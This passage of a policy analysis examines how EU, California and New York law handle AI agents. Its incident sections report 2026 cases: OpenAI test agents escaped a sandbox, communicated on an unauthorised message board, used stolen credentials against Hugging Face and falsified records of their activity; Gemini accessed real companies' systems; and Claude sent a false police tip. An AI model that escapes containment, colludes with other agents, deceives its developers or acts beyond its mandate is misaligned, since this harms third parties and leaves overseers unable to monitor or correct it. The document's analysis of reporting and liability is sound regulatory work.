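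Developers can still test some groups of agents, and the EU's code of practice lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. But Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the code does not explain how to reduce risks that arise only when agents interact, or whether model developers are responsible for them. Some remedies don't require changing the model. Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to instructions to avoid collusion, and any company using an agent could add such instructions.

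### Autonomy in the state laws

California's SB 53 mentions autonomous conduct directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk, like those in New York and Illinois, includes cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without "meaningful" human oversight.

These words describe a danger that the developer of a frontier model has to consider, but they create no duty for whoever makes an agent autonomous. A company that does not train a frontier model can give an agent access to a bank account, remove the approval step or build a powerful scaffold without coming under any of the three laws. A large developer also does not have to inspect the permissions a customer gives an agent when it assesses catastrophic risks.

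The word "meaningful" could cause disputes. Suppose an engineer approves 60 of an agent's requests in three minutes, and one approved request starts a cyberattack. The developer could argue that a person supervised the agent, while the state could reply that nobody can properly read a request every three seconds. The law has a separate item for a model that evades its developer's or user's control, but an agent that asked for permission and got it may not count as evading control.

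Interacting agents could also collude on prices, which could cost consumers billions of dollars. Price-fixing is not among the crimes in the definition, so antitrust law would have to deal with it.

### One injury and four companies

Suppose company A trains a frontier model, and company B uses it to build an agent that makes bookings. Company C, a clinic, uses B's agent to arrange transport for patients. Company D, a taxi firm, takes bookings through its own agent. C's agent treats a booking as final unless someone objects, but D's agent cancels any booking that the customer does not reconfirm the evening before. So no taxi arrives, and a patient misses dialysis and spends a week in hospital.

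This is miscoordination, as it was with the simulated cars. Both agents had the goal of getting the patient to travel, and each followed its own rule correctly. The table is based on the assumption that arranging ordinary transport is not a high-risk use.

| Company | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | Document the model and inform B; assess systemic risks if the model poses them | Transparency report; framework if A is large | Defective model, if the patient can prove it |
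| B, agent builder | Obey the bans; ensure that people the agent talks to know it is AI | None | Defective agent |
| C, clinic | Obey the bans | None | Negligent care |
| D, taxi firm | As C, and as B if it built its own agent | None | Breach of contract with C; perhaps negligence |

None of these regulatory duties clearly required anyone to check whether the two agents understood a booking the same way. Hacker and Holweg read the transparency rule as covering direct interaction with people, so it would not require two agents to disclose to each other that they are AI. A might have to report the injury under the EU's code if it learned that its model had contributed. It would probably have nothing to report in California, because a missed taxi is not a catastrophic risk or a loss of control.

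The patient would therefore depend on liability law, and would probably sue the clinic first. C could not easily blame its software. In a Canadian case that Hacker and Holweg describe, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate agent. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from arguing that AI caused a harm autonomously. But the patient would still have to show that C was careless, and C could reply that no clinic would have known about D's reconfirmation rule.

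A claim against B may be easier in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. A booking agent will obviously interact with other booking agents, so B should perhaps have made its agent ask for explicit confirmation.

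The patient would also need evidence of which agent dropped the booking. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, so C and D might both lack a full record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds no liability framework for failures that emerge from agents' coordination, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents whose decisions are fast, numerous and hard to interpret. Liability law can compensate this patient and give B a reason to change its product, but it is a less reliable way to prevent future accidents, particularly if each company can plausibly blame another.

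### What 177,000 tools reveal about agents

To prevent such accidents, a regulator would need to know what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or act on the outside world, and human experts agreed with 81% of the labels they checked.

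Tools that let AI agents take actions rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. They made up only 36% of published tools, so agents' users heavily favoured them. Most supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some could make payments. Software development tools accounted for 90% of downloads.

For these figures, Stein measured use by downloads, which were available for only about a fifth of the servers that provide the tools. A download does not show that an agent used a tool, and downloads may reflect developers trying out tools more than everyday work in hospitals or shops. The trend towards action is therefore better supported than the exact percentages.

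Stein suggests that governments monitor tools as well as models, and the institute tried this with UK financial authorities by tracking payment tools. A sudden rise in downloads of a money-transfer tool could warn a bank regulator before any accident. None of the frontier laws requires this kind of monitoring. The EU's rule on written agreements with suppliers probably excludes many of the tools in the study, because they are open-source. Reviewing every tool before publication would be impractical, since AI had helped to create 62% of the new servers by February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

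### Whether agents need their own legal category

Hacker and Holweg consider a new category, the "GPAI agent", for general agents that many companies build on. Their example is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world. It isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and its builder usually has none of the duties of a model provider, because building a scaffold around a model doesn't change its weights. As with models, checking such an agent once would be cheaper than having every customer check it.

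They nevertheless see "no major urgency" for reform. Much of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will cover some of the remaining risk. More rules would also burden the small companies that build many agents.

A new category for agents could also become outdated quickly. The Commission describes the boundary between agents and other AI as "blurry and still evolving", and Nannini and colleagues say legislators avoided regulating particular designs so that they would not have to keep revising the definitions. The Act's history supports this caution, since its original draft classified systems by purpose and lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models late in the process. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between provider and deployer is already breaking down for agents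 assembled from several companies' parts.

Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2026) go further and argue that ordinary software design already answers several legal worries about agents. An agent usually acts by sending a request to another company's server, which can refuse it. In the booking example, D could program its server to reject any booking without an explicit agreement on reconfirmation. This protects people only if D has a reason to do it, and D may not have known there was a problem until the accident.

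The risk that categories will become outdated is a good argument against writing a detailed definition of an agent into law, but a much weaker one against duties based on what software is allowed to do. A rule could require a log and a named responsible person whenever software makes payments without human approval, whether or not anyone calls that software an agent. Hacker and Holweg propose something similar for contracts, a "traffic light" that shows other people and machines how much authority an agent has.

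Gardhouse and Oueslati would start with technical standards and official guidance, which the EU can update faster than the Act. They want the standards to explain how oversight works for autonomous agents, and they want the Commission's AI Office to decide who must deal with risks that appear only when agents interact. In the booking example, that decision would determine whether A, B or nobody had to test the agent with other companies' agents before the clinic used it.

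## What the 2026 agent incidents show about the laws

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No customer was using the agents, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. The attack and several similar incidents therefore show how the laws apply when something goes wrong inside a developer's company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

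To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It confined the agents to a sandbox, a test environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents got out through an internal service, then entered Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

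METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

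*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) identifies two of the models involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. The other was the internal model, which was responsible for most of the attack.

### Incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents had already disrupted RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, in May. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. Outside researchers, who first connected the incident to OpenAI in September, reported that some of the packages had tried to steal credentials.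 OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations for the four months of silence and considers both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew about the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems.

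Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

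None of these incidents reportedly killed or injured anyone, and under the American laws that settles most of the legal questions.

### Four kinds of incident in California

SB 53 took effect in January, so its reporting duty applied during both OpenAI incidents. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
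|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury | No known theft of weights, and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An unsupervised cyberattack, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
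| A frontier model's deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Unlike the first three, the fourth does not require harm to have already happened. It also comes closest to matching the facts, because some of the agents falsified records of their own activity.

The fourth category has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI ran. That reading is probably too broad, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The company would have a better argument that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute that also published Herbosch's analysis, points out that a developer cannot judge this with confidence. A company that resolves the doubt in its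 own favour can decide not to report, and the state may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

The duty also covers only frontier models. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model took more than 10^26 operations to train. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't notice an incident has no deadline for reporting it. Suppose SB 53 had covered the RubyGems attack of 12 May, and OpenAI first learned of its role when the researchers published their findings on 11 September. A report filed on 26 September, four and a half months after the attack, would have met the deadline.

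Even a required report can be very short. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use and describe what happened in a "short and plain" statement. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation afterwards.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, arguing that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also depends on a compute threshold.

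### New York's 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have required a report in July. It probably would not have required one even if it had been in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) lists the same four kinds of incident, with the same requirements of death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe.

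New York's deadline is shorter and also better designed. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore could not delay the deadline by spending three weeks classifying the event. But it would still have no deadline for an incident it had failed to detect.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The new office may write rules requiring more information after a critical safety incident. If it keeps the statute's definition of such an incident, those rules would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

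### Models that are not on the European market

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" was already in force, but it is less clear that the Act required this report.

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and EU lawmakers did not adapt the definition when they added the rules for models. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch thinks only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. SB 53, by contrast, expressly counts intangible property towards its $1 billion threshold.

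The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, requires companies to report them. One example in the guidelines is "(self-)exfiltration", which means copying a model's weights out of a secure environment. Herbosch argues that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

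A second problem is that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the internal model. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Some legal scholars similarly argue that a model intended for the market must comply throughout its development, and that only enforcement must wait until launch. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is "product legislation" built on ideas such as placing something on the market.

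The Commission's position works better for a model on its way to release than for one that will never leave the company. That probably didn't matter in this case, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part in the attack, and a useful report had to describe the internal model too. If the same attack had involved only the internal model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

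The AI Office's powers raise the same difficulty. Since August it has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider cannot withdraw a model it never offered. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested regulators might require measures such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

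OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly and reporting only the worst cases.

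Soares describes the missing RubyGems report as one the Act required, but the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI says its agents misused a public website for harmless purposes, while outside researchers say the agents tried to steal credentials. It is unclear whether an attempt counts as a breach. A regulator would need the company's records to decide which account is right, and without a report it has to ask for them.

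### The laws behind California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

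The choice suggests that SB 53 alone did not give the state what it wanted, but SB 53 may still matter in the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could argue that it covers a breach of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Either could breach SB 53's rules on frameworks and false statements. Those rules apply even without a reportable incident, but unlike the general laws, they cover only catastrophic risk.

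They also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The fines are a smaller threat. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 occasions as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

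80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements to customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. California obtained the higher figure through an investigation and says OpenAI still refuses to describe them all in detail. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

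Others are relying on general laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LawAI thinks prosecutors could also try the main federal law against hacking, but courts would first have to decide whose intent counts when an agent breaks in. LawAI wants Congress to extend that law to companies that recklessly let their agents hack.

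### Whether the models or the company were at fault

One explanation for the attack is that the models were disposed to pursue a result by forbidden means. During an OpenAI test, they left the sandbox, attacked an uninvolved company and falsified records without anyone telling them to. In an earlier case, a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. OpenAI calls the problem "misalignment", which fits this explanation.

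California's complaint puts more blame on the testing environment and the organisation. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed sandbox without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and it blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, which is strong evidence of poor monitoring. Google's account of its own incident also suggests that the test was more at fault than the model, since Gemini apparently believed it was staying within the rules. Clearer limits might have been enough to stop it.

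The two explanations are compatible, and the complaint uses both. It describes OpenAI's models as deceptive and destructive, and alleges that the company tested them carelessly. The evidence against the company is easier to interpret, because a company should notice when 700 of its agents spend more than two days attacking someone else, whatever the models' dispositions.

The evidence about dispositions is less clear, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its released models have. Similar incidents at three companies could come from similar training or from similar mistakes in building tests. To separate these causes, researchers could run several models, each with and without its safeguards, in identical copies of the sandbox connected to a simulated internet. If some models stayed inside and others broke out, differences between the models would help explain the breakouts. If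 nearly all of them broke out, they could still share a weakness from training, so the researchers would also need to vary the sandbox and the instructions.

If the models' dispositions were the main cause, the law should concentrate on how developers train models and what developers must establish before using them. If the organisation was mainly at fault, the law should set requirements for sandboxes, monitoring and staff, perhaps including a hazard analysis before each dangerous test. Better rules for testing models could increase the danger if those rules ignore the test environment. The EU's code requires elicitation, which may mean removing safeguards, and a model without safeguards needs a stronger sandbox.

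### Proposals to widen reporting

A California executive order directs a state agency to recommend amendments, including a revised definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like the one at OpenAI. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events whether or not anyone is harmed, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. It is easier for an official to check whether these events happened than to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has "materially increased".

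LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model, so a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, whether released, internal or still in training. This would remove the uncertainty about OpenAI's internal model. It would also cover Claude Haiku 4.5, the relatively small Anthropic model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, if that tip met the new definition. Developers would have to keep evidence for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look. The state could compel records and testimony.

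Others want similar changes. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI thinks companies' voluntary reports are not enough and wants the government to see more of what developers do internally. Herbosch proposes extending EU reporting to models used only internally when an incident has a substantial effect within the EU, though he is unsure the current Act allows this.

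A broad duty would produce many more reports. The nonprofits' complaint cites accounts that developers were investigating thousands of attacks and losses of control. If California received 2,000 reports a year and an official spent two hours on each, reading them would take 4,000 hours, which is about a year's work for two full-time employees. Properly investigating even a tenth of them would take far longer. The state could require prompt reports of the worst events and a periodic list of the rest.

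*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) informs such choices by examining incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including how they handle near misses and combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. Herbosch cites aviation, where a person who reports an incident can be protected from sanctions. This protection encourages honesty, but shielding a company from every penalty would also weaken suits like California's. He suggests a milder version, in which the AI Office treats companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

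Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, would extend regulation beyond frontier developers. They argue that a compute threshold cannot account for agents, and that New York should also consider a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In their main example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that openly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. LawAI's amendments would not cover such a case if no frontier developer had made the model.

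The developer of an open model may also never learn what someone does with a copy. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. That would bring in people with direct knowledge of an incident, such as the staff of RubyGems, who saw the malicious packages months before anyone publicly identified their source. It would also bring in many small organisations, so Matias and Zhang call for common standards and for systems that make reporting cheaper. They also propose clear rules on conflicts of interest, because some companies with the most to report have reasons not to report it.

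## Whether the focus on models came from developers

Critics who say that lawmakers took their approach from AI developers make three separate claims: that the laws resemble developers' own safety documents, that lawmakers copied those documents, and that the copying led lawmakers to neglect other risks. The resemblance is clear, at least in the state laws, and California did copy a few provisions. But the drafting history gives little evidence that copying caused the neglect. Earlier bills in California and New York covered more, but lost much of it through a veto and negotiations.

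### What the laws share with developers' documents

California's legislature acknowledged the resemblance in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It stated that the major developers had already made publishing frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, so reporting had to become compulsory.

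Large developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. SB 53 also lets developers put the required information in such a card instead of writing a separate transparency report. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had asked for something similar in July 2025, when the bill had no such rule. The rule mainly saves paperwork, since the card must still contain the required information.

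Anthropic supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes a letter in which the company wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Anthropic gave its framework and system cards as examples, and the description is fair for those two documents.

Other parts of SB 53, such as its duties to report incidents and to send the state summaries of risk assessments for the internal use of models, went further than the published frameworks and cards. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them every month on how the company has responded. The state can also fine a company that breaks a promise in its own framework, though the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual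 revenue. Some companies may have done some of these things privately, but they could have stopped at any time.

The laws and the companies' frameworks may resemble each other because they share a source, so the resemblance alone does not prove copying. Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating frontier models in a paper published in July 2023, two months before Anthropic released the first version of its framework. Only some of these researchers worked at AI companies, so it is hard to say whether the idea came from the industry.

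### SB 1047 and the veto

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored Scott Wiener's SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. As of June 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The 10^26 threshold probably did not come from developers' frameworks, which mostly base their thresholds on capabilities. A US executive order had already used the same number in October 2023.

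The duties covered much more than the model weights. Developers had to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes caused by their models, including copies that someone had given tools or combined with other software. They also had to report within 72 hours any incident in which a model did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The committee nevertheless thought the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". A bill's requirements could therefore resemble developers' stated practices and still cover tools and other software.

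Legislators had also seen the arguments for looking beyond the model. The committee quoted guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, that an AI system's risks depend partly on who operates it, how people use it and how it interacts with other AI systems. The committee also doubted that developers could guarantee a model's safety against all the fine-tuning that the bill left them responsible for. It calculated from OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

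Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and that its requirements did not depend on "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. He thought it would impose strict standards on large models even when they were used for basic tasks.

Industry groups had also wanted to move responsibility away from developers. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with users who intend harm, because a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. This makes it hard to believe that the industry as a whole wanted the law to focus on models.

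### The expert report and the clearest case of copying

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025, and the Assembly committee relied on it heavily when revising SB 53, Wiener's next bill.

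The experts concluded that no single threshold was adequate for every purpose. They thought training compute might work best as an easy first filter to find companies that deserved closer attention. They cited the EU AI Act as a more flexible approach, since it lets officials consider other facts about a model, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. This measures deployment, and California could have adopted something similar. The experts also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies can build powerful models.

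Despite that warning, SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test. The committee took the test's original $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had recently published.

The committee also copied developers' capability thresholds. The expert report had quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and an OpenAI system card warning that the company's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee noted that such thresholds were "ubiquitous" in the industry, and in July 2025 Wiener agreed to require developers to disclose theirs.

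The committee wanted to use the thresholds to hold companies to account. Under the July amendments, developers would have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed a threshold, and to describe to what extent outsiders could reproduce their assessments. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked every year whether companies were following their own rules. The enacted law includes the thresholds but none of these three requirements.

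The expert report also influenced the list of harms. It advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor had in 2024, and the committee presented the definition of catastrophic risk as a way to do this. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead authors, has since written with Narayanan and Kapoor. So California's law covers so few harms partly because of a principle that leading critics of model regulation share.

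### What changed before SB 53 passed

By September 2025 Wiener had narrowed the bill considerably. The committee said that he did so "to address opposition concerns" and listed the main changes. The table compares the June 2024 version of SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53 with the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and other software | Expressly covered | No separate rule | No separate rule |
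| A model that escapes control | Report if it demonstrably raises the risk of a catastrophe | Report if it causes death, injury or loss of property | Report if it causes death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to avoid controls | No separate category | Report | Report only if catastrophic risk has materially increased |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Required before use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |

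Some of the changes match particular complaints. In July the trade groups objected to the phrases "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention" in the definition of a dangerous capability, and to the bill's counting harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. None of these phrases is in the enacted law.

The narrower reporting rule mattered when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the July 2025 amendments, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack, because some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. The state would not have needed to show that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That draft also covered all of a large developer's foundation models, so OpenAI's internal model would not have needed to cross the compute threshold. LawAI's 2026 proposal to attach the reporting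 duty to the developer would restore much of what the legislature removed.

Companies and their trade groups therefore influenced what the law leaves out, but mainly by lobbying against provisions they disliked. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted a law based on "model risk, not developer size", while the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, wanted the threshold to depend on capabilities, deployment and particular uses. Anthropic backed the narrower bill.

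Those negotiations cannot explain every gap. SB 1047's language on tools and other software was already missing from SB 53 in July 2025, before most of the narrowing. The most likely reason is that Wiener wanted to avoid a second veto, since the committee described the new bill as a "very light-touch approach".

### What New York removed, and who asked

New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), in June 2025. It would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be dangerous if someone modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. Goemans and colleagues later warned that testing might miss additions like these. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

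It covered some smaller models made by distillation. A company that had already spent $100 million on computing to train frontier models would also have had duties for a distilled model that cost $6 million, even if that model was far below the compute threshold. A start-up that had spent only that $6 million would not have been covered.

Governor Hochul asked for most of the changes that followed. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the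 maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

New York dropped its distillation clause when it adopted California's definition of a frontier model, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. It also replaced its testing requirements with California's list of topics for frameworks, which does not specifically mention extra computing power or other software.

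The industry had an indirect role. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' competing wish for stronger rules. A political group opposed to the bill had announced that it would campaign against Bores's run for Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law because it was similar to California's. None of this shows that a particular company asked Hochul to remove the distillation clause.

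Even less is known about the removal of the audit requirement. The original bill required developers to hire outside auditors. MultiState reports that an amendment removed this requirement before the governor became involved, but does not say who wanted the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists annual audits among the law's requirements, but the bill the legislature passed contains no such requirement.

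One of Hochul's changes does deal with what happens after release. If another company has modified a model, the original developer can state in an incident report what it does not know. This goes a small way toward answering the complaint, which trade groups also made in California, that a developer often has no control over what others build with its model.

### Europe started with applications

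The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems mostly by their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became harder to rely on a list of uses alone, since one model could serve nearly all of them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of foundation models, and negotiators agreed on the final model rules that December.

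The Parliament's vote came three months before Anthropic published its first framework, so the EU cannot have copied its decision to regulate models from such documents. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of these models through codes of conduct, and some European AI companies supported them. The EU's 2025 code of practice, with its risk tiers and safety margins, resembles developers' frameworks much more closely, but by then the Act already had rules for both models and uses.

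The EU has rules on both models and applications, so rules on models do not have to replace rules on applications. The EU later delayed its high-risk rules, but none of the reasons it gave for the delay concerned the rules on models.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The state laws probably don't cover unfair hiring and slow triage mainly because lawmakers set out to prevent catastrophes. Every version of these bills focused on mass casualties or enormous damage, even SB 1047, which covered far more of the software around a model. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 did not change this aim, and he agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

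Legislators also addressed other uses of AI in separate bills. MultiState counts ten AI laws that New York enacted in 2025. One requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about harming themselves, and another bars landlords from using algorithms to avoid competing on rents. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that revised SB 53, had her own bill on automated decisions. These examples are evidence that frontier models did not take up all of lawmakers' attention, though they do not show that the other laws are adequate.

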